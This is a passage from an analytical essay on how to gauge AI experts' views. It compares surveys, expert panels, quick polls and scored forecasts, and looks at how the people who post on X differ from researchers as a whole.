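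Grace's replies concern the 2023 survey. She first points out that hardly anyone who started answering quit over the risk questions. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and respondents answered on average 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could have seen at most the first three pages, and extinction isn't mentioned until the third.

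She concedes that AI safety researchers are probably keener than others to take part. To estimate the largest share of the sample they could make up, she uses a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal". Almost any safety researcher would choose that answer, so they can't make up much more than a tenth of the sample.

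For her best check, she looked only at respondents at the other end of the same scale, who had thought about these effects "a little" or "very little", which meant at most that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. Such people are unlikely to have spent fifteen minutes on a survey because they feared AI. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is strong evidence that worried enthusiasts did not produce the 5% median.

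It is less informative about the opposite bias, from researchers who refuse because they find the topic ridiculous or harmful. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined a quick way to say why. Only 12 did, and two of them mentioned not wanting to encourage campaigns to slow AI down or to draw attention away from other problems. Grace cites a tiny informal poll suggesting perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, and she thinks the effect would be small even if that is right.

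The arithmetic supports Grace. Of the roughly 20,000 people invited in 2023, about 17,200 didn't answer, and a tenth of those is about 1,700, or 8.6% of everyone invited. If all 1,700 would have put the risk at zero and the remaining non-respondents resemble those who answered, the median for the whole group would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile of the sample, which Grace reports is still 5%. This result depends mostly on the assumption about the remaining non-respondents, which no one has tested directly.

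Some groups respond less often than others. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average invitee to take part, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But they make up only about a tenth of the survey population, so if their average answer differed from men's by ten percentage points, their lower response rate would change the overall result by about a third of a percentage point. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond. They expected HLMI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate makes researchers as a whole look less concerned than they are.

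*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found different gaps in its survey of researchers who had published at the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS conferences. Respondents had lower h-indexes than non-respondents and were more likely to work in universities. The h-index measures how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite the work. Busy, well-known people in industry are thus especially likely to ignore a questionnaire, and PageRank puts these same people at the top of a tracker's list.

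People sometimes take part for reasons unrelated to AI. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, invited NeurIPS and ICML authors to talk about their work, without mentioning AI safety in the invitation. Gates recalls that fewer than 5% accepted, and thought this favoured friendly, sociable people with time to spare, as well as those who wanted the money. It is unclear whether such people's views on AI differ from their colleagues'.

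Grace suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 and measuring whether their answers differ. Given what happened with $100, it might be better to choose 500 invitees at random and follow up with them in every polite way. If 60% answered, the 300 responses would have a random error of nearly six percentage points, more than twice as large as in the main survey. But only 40% of the group would be missing, and comparing the two sets of answers would show roughly how much non-response distorts the main survey.

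### Other ways to ask

Response rates are hard to compare because surveyors count different things. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), researchers asked random attendees at AI conferences in the summer of 2018 to take part. They collected 406 email addresses and got 164 complete responses, a rate of 40.4%. That is far higher than 15%, but it leaves out everyone who refused when asked in person, and an email survey would have counted those people as non-respondents.

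A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had over 4,000 respondents, 53% more than the largest AI Impacts survey. Grace puts its response rate at 4%. She also says the team excluded about 20% of completed responses, didn't clearly explain how they chose the population and don't appear to have reported any check on non-response. She runs a rival survey, so she isn't neutral, but readers can verify these points. If she is right, the survey's larger size is no reason to trust it more.

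The results show how much answers depend on the form of the question. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, almost certainly the same one, in which people could name their main concern in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk. Yet half of the AI Impacts respondents, asked directly for a probability, gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. A researcher can hold both views if she thinks disaster is possible but worries more often about misinformation. Still, someone who saw only one of these surveys would get a misleading idea of how much researchers think about existential risk.

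The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, reduces delays by surveying the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), known as LEAP, describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. New questions can be sent quickly because the panel already exists. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute collected forecasts in April and May 2026 of the length of software tasks that AI systems will be able to complete, using a measure from the research organisation METR. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results on 8 May, when the survey was nearly over. The panel still lagged behind the news, and people who answered early had less information than those who answered late.

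LEAP's results can also be compared with the views of prominent people. Portfolio reports that LEAP's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI laboratories. Some of them rank highly on lists such as Digg's, so anyone who took their posts as the view of the field would overestimate how fast experts expect AI to advance. But the institute chose the panel, so the median describes only its members, not a wider population such as all NeurIPS authors.

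An error in the first LEAP report shows how easily a survey result can be misreported. The institute described several scenarios for AI in 2030, including one of rapid progress, and asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually say that each scenario was closest to reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The report presented this as the probability that experts gave to rapid progress. But a panellist who was certain that most of the panel would choose a slower scenario could still answer 23%, if he expected that share to choose the rapid one. After the blogger titotal and others pointed this out, the institute rewrote the passage to match the question. Critics could find the mistake because the institute had published its exact wording, whereas someone who infers expert opinion from posts has no question wording to publish.

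In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again, which encourages more thought but makes their answers less independent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study of 272 experts for the MIT AI Risk Initiative. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that they put the chance of dangerous AI capabilities causing a catastrophe by 2030, defined as mass casualties or losses above $100 billion, at 21.5%. Cyberattacks and AI-enabled weapons came next at 21%, followed by concentration of power at 18%. The half-point difference between the first two is too small to show which worries experts more.

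Discussion between rounds can correct misunderstandings, but it can also make people converge on a number because others gave it, much as reposting can on X. The study's subject may also have affected who joined. Judging by its author list, the participants included staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and of an AI security programme at Berkeley, other academics, and people with no institution. Such a group is well suited to comparing risks but a poor choice for finding out how worried the average AI researcher is. AI Impacts hides its survey's topic so that the topic doesn't affect who takes part.

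Quick polls can gather opinions almost as fast as events unfold. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online poll by the publication Cybernews, run from 1 to 9 October 2026 among 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, including preprints. Of these, 39.2% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems and another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause. Playtech doesn't give a response rate or explain how Cybernews found the participants. Even if they were a random sample, the 39.2% would have a margin of error of more than nine percentage points.

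The combined 55% in the Cybernews survey is higher than the 34% in the AI Impacts survey who preferred a slower pace, but the gap may not mean that researchers have become much more cautious since 2024. Cybernews asked a different question of a different group, within weeks of the Coxon thread, when the dangers of AI were all over the news. Any of these differences could explain the gap. To find out how much opinion had changed, someone would have to put the AI Impacts question to a new sample from the same sampling frame.

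### What to use each method for

None of these surveys included a question about which developments of the past few months researchers thought had mattered most. Surveyors usually ask about the distant future, the size of various risks or what governments should do, so the results can't replace a tracker or be used to check whether one picked the right stories. In principle, someone could survey a known list of authors twice a year, showing them a random selection of recent papers, products and laws and asking which they had heard of and which had changed their work. The results would arrive too late for monitoring, but they would provide a benchmark that didn't depend on who posts.

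The table compares the methods as people use them now. "Invited panels" covers LEAP and the MIT study, and the quick poll is Cybernews's.

| | AI Impacts survey | Invited panels | Quick poll | Expert attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Authors at six named venues | Experts the organisers recruited | 103 authors of AI papers, recruitment unclear | Accounts the builder chose |
| Speed | 3 to 21 months from answers to results | Weeks to months | Days to weeks | Minutes to hours |
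| Control of the question | Full, with random tests of wording | Full, with repeated rounds | Full | None |
| Cost | About $100,000 in payments to respondents | Continuing work for organisers and experts | Low | Free to readers, but builders pay for data |
| Monitoring | No | Little | Little | Yes, with unknown accuracy |
| Forecasting | Yes, but wording changes the dates | Yes, if the question has a checkable outcome | Rough time bands only | Rarely, as few posts have a date and an outcome |
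| What the field believes | Best of the four, if non-respondents are similar | The panel's own views | A rough hint | No |

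## The case for trusting only scored forecasts and measurements

Some sceptics want to see how people's earlier opinions turned out before trusting their current ones, because neither a large survey nor a famous name makes an opinion accurate. When something can be measured directly, such as the share of programming problems a model can solve, they prefer the measurement to anyone's opinion.

### Tetlock's political experts

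The best-known evidence for this position comes from politics. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this raised the question of what made them experts. Tetlock decided to score experts' forecasts. According to the Journal of Accountancy, he collected 82,361 forecasts over 20 years from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends.

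Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that Tetlock had experts divide ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping what it had or gaining some at the next election. Seven points meant a probability of 70%. Because the three outcomes covered every possibility, nobody could later claim to have meant something else. Tetlock could also compare the experts with chance, which gives each outcome a probability of one third. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the experts did no better than chance.

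Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand were "more overconfident than their colleagues who eked out existences far from the limelight". Overconfident experts give probabilities more extreme than the results justify, as when events they call 95% certain happen only 70% of the time. Tetlock partly blamed the media. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he advised experts who want media attention not to be diffident. In his article *How accurate are your pet pundits* (2010), he named people who predict booms and dooms as the most reliable over-claimers.

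Tetlock's results may not apply directly to AI researchers on X. His prominent experts owed their fame largely to journalists, whereas an account with a high PageRank owes it to other practitioners, who may be harder to impress with a confident manner. Tetlock also told Knowledge at Wharton that political experts are very good at asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures. Those skills help with monitoring, so his results count mainly against using prominent people as forecasters.

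### The Brier score

A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives 90% to an event that fails to happen scores 0.9², or 0.81, while someone who gave it 60% scores 0.36. If the event does happen, they score 0.01 and 0.16. Always answering 50% earns 0.25.

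When forecasts are scored by squared error, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 60% chance. If she says 60%, her expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24. If she says 90% to sound decisive, which might help her on television, it rises to 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.33.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Jacob Coxon's colleague at Anthropic gave a greater than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. If we read that as 10% and it doesn't happen, he will score 0.01, and someone who said 1% will score 0.0001. Both scores are excellent, although the colleague's estimate was ten times as high. Scores can also be compared only between people who forecast the same questions, because anyone can earn a low average by forecasting things that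 are nearly certain.

### Why most posts have no score

Most posts lack a date, a probability or an agreed test, and many lack all of them. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said we will see ten-person, billion-dollar companies "pretty soon". If there are none in 2030, he can still say they are coming. The economist Tyler Cowen told Altman that he expected billion-dollar companies run by two or three people within about two and a half years. Cowen's forecast has a deadline but no probability, and it isn't clear whether contractors would count toward the two or three people.

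For *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute needed a question precise enough to score, so it asked in which year at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would first report valuations of $10 billion each, in 2025 dollars. The median expert gave this a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2032.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did something similar for Anthropic's prediction that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he wrote his own definition of powerful AI and gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. He thought Anthropic deserved some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it had been more precise.

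### Some forecasts that can be scored

A public forecast can be scored fairly if it specifies a quantity or event and a date, and if the result is now known from a source other than the forecaster. Even then, we can usually score it only as right or wrong, because public figures seldom give probabilities.

In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. A year later, the industry-wide figure was far lower. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* reports a measurement across 4.2 million developers, which found that AI had generated 26.9% of production code. Amodei's wording was loose enough that he could have meant only code at the leading AI companies, but on the plain reading he was badly wrong about the date.

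In 2025, Cowen and the statistician Nate Silver disagreed about when AI would match the best human forecasters. Silver said 10 to 15 years and Cowen said one to two, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, who work on ForecastBench, a test that scores AI systems and people on the same questions about real events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and its result was closer to Cowen's prediction than to Silver's.

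Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* had objected that most of the questions resolved so far were short-term. The objection is reasonable, though Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* also notes that AI systems did significantly worse when the institute tested them about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Silver could still be right about some harder version of the task, but he would have to specify which version he means.

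Sceptics of rapid AI progress are more likely to be right when their deadlines are short. At the start of 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not arrive that year. He was right, but so was nearly everyone else, and the same prediction will be right every year until AGI arrives. *My AI Predictions for 2027* makes a riskier prediction, that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. It can't be scored until then, and people will probably disagree about what counts as "meaningfully".

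In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. According to the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. His forecast now looks too low, though the top of his range equals the bottom of METR's.

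Zvi adds that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either, while people inside the laboratories had been loudly announcing it. This is a reason to listen to insiders. But their warnings mostly came without numbers, and insiders also made the 90% forecast about code.

The most impressive record may be Daniel Kokotajlo's. In 2021 he published a description of the next five years of AI, and Scott Alexander judged in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he had got nearly all of it right. The errors included expecting American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024, when they came in late 2022, and predicting a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't materialise. Alexander had by then worked with Kokotajlo on a new scenario, so he was not neutral. As with the analysts who followed DeepSeek early, we would also need to know how many similar predictions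 failed.

### Scoring surveys and panels

Surveys have the advantage that nobody chooses the forecasts after the outcomes are known. AI Impacts' 2016 survey asked researchers about many narrower milestones besides high-level machine intelligence, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. The researchers estimated an even chance that AI would translate languages as well as people do by 2024 and write high-school essays by 2026. Chatbots were writing decent school essays by 2023, about three years early, and translation arrived roughly on time, at least for widely spoken languages. If the full set of forecasts was well judged, about half the milestones should arrive early, but two milestones are too few to test that.

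The Forecasting Research Institute has done a more thorough check. In 2022 it collected forecasts from 169 subject experts and superforecasters on questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biological threats. By the time it published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

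| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, underestimated it more. They gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% probability, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. But both groups expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

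Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two trivial rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule. This is a fairly strong argument for outsiders to look at a graph of past measurements before asking anyone's opinion.

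In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions also had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of human extinction. A good record of predicting next year's test scores may therefore be little help in deciding whose estimate of that risk to believe.

The institute's monthly panel, LEAP, also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, its median forecast for the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, about five years earlier than forecast.

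The experts' forecast was wrong about the highest score, which is what the question asked for, but it may have been less wrong about what the models could do. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that this set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The leading models before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, a result of five out of 15 is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

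Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress. Respondents to another survey expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to be 88% at the end of 2025, but it was 81%. The same respondents predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' actual combined revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

Forecasts of general AI on Metaculus, a site that combines the predictions of many volunteers, can't yet be scored, but we can see how they have changed. In 2020 the typical estimate was several decades away. By the spring of 2025 the median was around 2031, and it has moved comparatively little since. If forecasters made full use of what they knew, their next revision would be as likely to go up as down. The long slide toward earlier dates suggests that they reacted too slowly, although a few large surprises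 such as ChatGPT could also have caused it. Even the current estimate is easy to misquote, since the median and the most likely date can be far apart. In 2025 the most likely date was around the end of 2027, four years before the median, because forecasters allowed for the possibility that general AI would take many decades.

### How AI 2027 has done

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is a story about AI progress with unusually many numbers, but it is not quite a forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the story's authors, says they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, even if any particular detail was unlikely. Its timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The story doesn't attach a probability to each event, so it can't be given a Brier score.

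In early 2026, the AI 2027 team concluded that progress on the quantities they could measure had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

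The authors deserve credit for publishing this, and their spreadsheet lets others check it. But the 65% depends on how they averaged. Seven of their 15 predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged within each category first. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. On one measure, the length of coding task that AI can complete, actual progress was 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their original model but 0.66 times the pace shown in their published graph. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error.

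*AI 2027* projected that AI would make the leading company's software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Zvi reads METR's finding at Anthropic as several months ahead of that schedule. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because METR measured the pace of improvement against an earlier period in which AI was already giving some help. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is also wide enough that progress could be behind or ahead of the schedule. As of November 2026, *AI 2027* seems to have been too fast about 2025 but may have been about right on this measure for 2026.

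### What developers believed and what METR measured

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR study by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), tested whether software developers with direct experience of AI can accurately judge whether it saves them time. The researchers recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI tools. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, using AI to write more code than a task needed would not make them look more productive.

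The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had shortened them by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were no more accurate. Machine-learning specialists predicted a 38% reduction in time, and economists predicted 39%.

The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is very uncertain. The study also tested tools from early 2025, used by people who knew their projects extremely well, so we can't conclude from it that AI slows programmers down in general. But it shows that people can be wrong about the direction of an effect they have just experienced, which weakens the case for relying on engineers' posts about how much faster a new model makes them.

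METR began a larger study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time AI appeared to cut task times, by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR (2026) told readers not to rely on these numbers, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks, and one participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

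The coin flip can't correct for this, because it only applies to tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI cuts the time needed by 60% on three of them and by 10% on the other seven. The true saving is 25%, but if she withholds those three, the trial will measure 10%. The same kind of selection bias affects surveys. It probably affected the first trial a little too, since one participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had held back tasks he found too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

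METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot designed to avoid this problem. Everyone worked on the same task, making a training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. Since nobody had to work without AI, there was less reason to refuse. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared the two models on only a single task, and it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

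Self-reports have not become obviously more reliable since then. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. The company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both could be true, because a person who writes code much faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish. But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers.

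### What measurements miss

Defenders of expert judgement reasonably reply that measurement is narrower than it looks and depends on experts anyway. Once models solve nearly every problem in a test, the test no longer distinguishes a good model from a better one, and harder tests take time and money to build. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

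A test also covers only what its designers thought to include. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities. Averages can also hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Two engineers may therefore both be right when one posts that a model is useless for her job and the other posts that it has taken over his.

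Measurements also depend on experts' choices about what to measure and how. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's figure for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and is 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as they would have to trust a researcher on X who says she has seen something important but can't describe it. METR deserves that trust more than most people who post, because it explained its methods and said what was missing.

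Scored forecasts have a similar limit, since they cover only questions that someone thought to ask beforehand, which may leave out a resignation, an unknown laboratory or a new way of programming. Measurements may also arrive late. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic before it could publish a number for something that, by Zvi's account, insiders had been saying all along. Someone who followed those insiders would have heard the news sooner, but would have had no good way to distinguish it from the forecast about 90% of code.

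## Who posts and who stays silent

A tracker of expert opinion on social media counts a researcher's view only if she is on the platform, posts there, posts often enough to be noticed, is free to discuss the subject, and is on the tracked panel. Even mild filters can add up to a large distortion. Suppose researchers are evenly split on a question, and one side is 1.2 times as likely as the other to pass each of these five filters. That side ends up about 2.5 times as likely to be visible, so the even split looks like 71% against 29%. Filters that favour opposite sides would partly cancel out, so it matters which side each one favours.

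### Being on the platform

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey covered people who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 327 who answered, 18% routinely posted on Twitter (now X), 58% followed it but didn't often post, and 21% had no account, rarely looked at it or didn't use it for research.

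These figures probably overstate how much the field used Twitter. Only about 5% of the 6,323 eligible authors responded, and 37% of the respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter.

The survey also over-represented Americans, who made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body. For Asia and the Pacific, the figures were 8% and 26%. Michael and colleagues suspect that advertising on Twitter and through their own contacts caused much of this imbalance. Answers also differed by region. In the United States, 61% of respondents thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, compared with 31% in Europe. A panel drawn from English-language X will therefore tend to over-represent American views, and it will miss work discussed mainly on WeChat or Zhihu.

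Some academics left Twitter (now X) after Elon Musk bought it. A 2025 study by Kevin Munger and James Bisbee, summarised by PoliSciData, found that academics became less active after the takeover. Those with verified accounts cut back more on writing posts than on replying and sharing, so a tracker based on shares would have shown less of the decline than one based on original posts. The effect on AI researchers may have been smaller. Munger told PsyPost that Twitter had been especially important to social scientists, and Axios still described X as the AI community's group chat in September 2026.

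Many of the academics who left X went to Bluesky, a rival network. In an essay about his research, *Political Expression of Academics on Twitter*, Prashant Garg of Imperial College London writes that this move "appears largely driven by political factors". If he is right, the people who stayed on X differ politically from those who left, and probably also on related questions such as whether governments should regulate AI. Someone who watched only X could then see opinion on regulation appear to shift even if no researcher had changed their mind.

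### Posting at all, and posting often

Most researchers on Twitter mainly read. In the NLP survey, only about a quarter of those who used it for their work posted routinely. *Academic information on Twitter*, a 2018 survey of people who tweeted about research, found that assistant professors were among the heaviest users, followed by associate professors. That makes sense, since people early in their careers have the most to gain from becoming known. But most respondents came from the social sciences and humanities, so the pattern may not hold in AI.

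Fear of looking partisan keeps some people quiet. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025), in *Politicized Scientists*, found that scientists who post political views lose credibility with the public, and that stronger views lead to a greater loss. The scientists they surveyed were aware of this penalty. A cautious researcher therefore has a reason to post about her new paper and say nothing about a proposed AI law. Posts about the law will come disproportionately from people who feel strongly or have little to lose.

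Academics vary widely in how much they post. In *Political expression of academics on Twitter*, Garg and Fetzer (2025) linked the accounts of 99,274 academics in many fields to their publication records and collected about 138 million of their posts from 2016 to 2022. The most active 5% wrote a quarter of the posts, while the least active half wrote 15%. On average, someone in the top group posted about 17 times as much as someone in the bottom half. The 5% with the most followers had 40% of all followers.

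Garg and Fetzer appear to have ranked people separately on each measure, so the 5% who write a quarter of the posts may not be the 5% who hold 40% of the followers. Having fewer citations than average would also mean little, because most members of a randomly chosen group would be below average too. The academics in the sample had 1,370 citations on average but a median of only 213, because a few people had very high totals.

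In the paper, citations had almost no correlation with visibility, whether measured by number of posts (−0.02) or followers (0.09). Garg and Fetzer conclude that leading academics are not typically influencers and that the public may get a distorted picture of scholarship. A blogger disagrees in *The tone and expression of academics on X (or Twitter)* (2026), arguing that such weak correlations suggest Twitter has a cross-section of academics, because the correlations should be negative if the best scholars avoided it.

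The blogger is right about the correlations among people who post. But the sample included only academics who posted in both the first half of 2016 and the second half of 2022, so it can't show whether those who never post have more or fewer citations. The study also wasn't about AI researchers, who may behave differently.

On at least one subject, climate action, academics with large audiences expressed less support than experts with small ones. Garg and Fetzer scored posts from −1 for opposition to 1 for support. Academics with high reach but no expertise in the subject averaged 0.07, experts with high reach 0.13, and experts with low reach 0.16. These differences are small, and what people choose to post may not exactly match what they believe. Still, anyone who chose whom to follow by audience size would have somewhat underestimated the experts' support.

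### Being free to speak

People who work at AI companies usually can't discuss unreleased models or internal test results until their employer does. They therefore post more about launches and published papers than about failed training runs or worrying test results, which may be more important.

Secrecy seems to restrict facts more than opinions. Palisade Research, a non-profit, recently published video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Czech site SMARTmania, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. So at least some employees can voice alarming opinions on camera and keep their jobs.

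Former employees can speak more freely about what they saw, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic, but what they know soon goes out of date. They are also more likely to be unhappy with the company than those who stayed. An outsider may therefore hear a lot of enthusiasm from current employees and alarm from former ones, but little from people with mixed views of their employer.

### Getting on to a panel

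Researchers were expanding small sets of seed accounts into larger panels long before today's trackers. In *Tweeting AI*, Manikonda and Kambhampati (2017) started with 100 hand-picked AI experts and expanded the list to 9,851 accounts. They kept accounts whose biographies contained words related to AI and rejected those with words related to politics, business or the news media. For comparison, they collected posts by about 33,000 other people who had used hashtags such as #ai.

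The largest topic among lay posters was how automation would affect the future (37% of their AI posts), while among experts it was the technical side of building AI systems (25%). Part of this difference may come from the selection rules, which could have excluded AI researchers who mentioned politics in their biographies. India was one of the ten most common locations among lay posters but not among experts, which may reflect where experts live or whom the first 100 followed.

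Manikonda and Kambhampati reported that experts and lay posters were both positive about AI, but that the experts were more negative than the lay posters. Their numbers don't support the second claim very well. Experts used more negative emotional words than lay posters (scores of 0.60 and 0.25), but they also used more positive ones (3.25 and 0.82), and their ratio of positive to negative was higher (5.4 against 3.3).

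### What NLP researchers thought their colleagues believed

Researchers who follow the public discussion can still misjudge their own field. Michael and colleagues asked respondents whether they agreed with each statement and what share of eligible authors they thought would agree. The table compares the actual share with the average prediction.

| Statement | Agreed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
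| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| Anonymous review is worth restricting how authors share papers under review | 63% | 51% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |

Respondents made their largest error about scaling, thinking that nearly half their colleagues held a view that only about one in six held. Michael and colleagues suggest that the popular discussion of ever-larger models didn't reflect what the field as a whole believed. They suggest that the error about anonymity arose in a similar way, because people had debated it intensely on Twitter and its critics may have been over-represented there.

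The survey doesn't show that Twitter caused these mistakes, since respondents also heard their colleagues' views at conferences and read papers from companies that were betting on scale. They also estimated the field's views on language understanding almost exactly, even though that subject was argued about in public too. The most confident respondents were off by 20.9 percentage points on average, slightly more than any other group. People inside the field can misjudge its views by 30 points, so an outsider who relies on posts will probably do no better.

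An over-represented view can still be correct. Language models have improved enormously since 2022, largely because companies used more computing power and data, although they also developed new training methods. The 17% may have been closer to the truth than the majority. Readers who took the enthusiasm for scaling as a forecast would have done fairly well, even though they would have been badly wrong to take it as the opinion of the field.

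### How a weak correlation causes a large error

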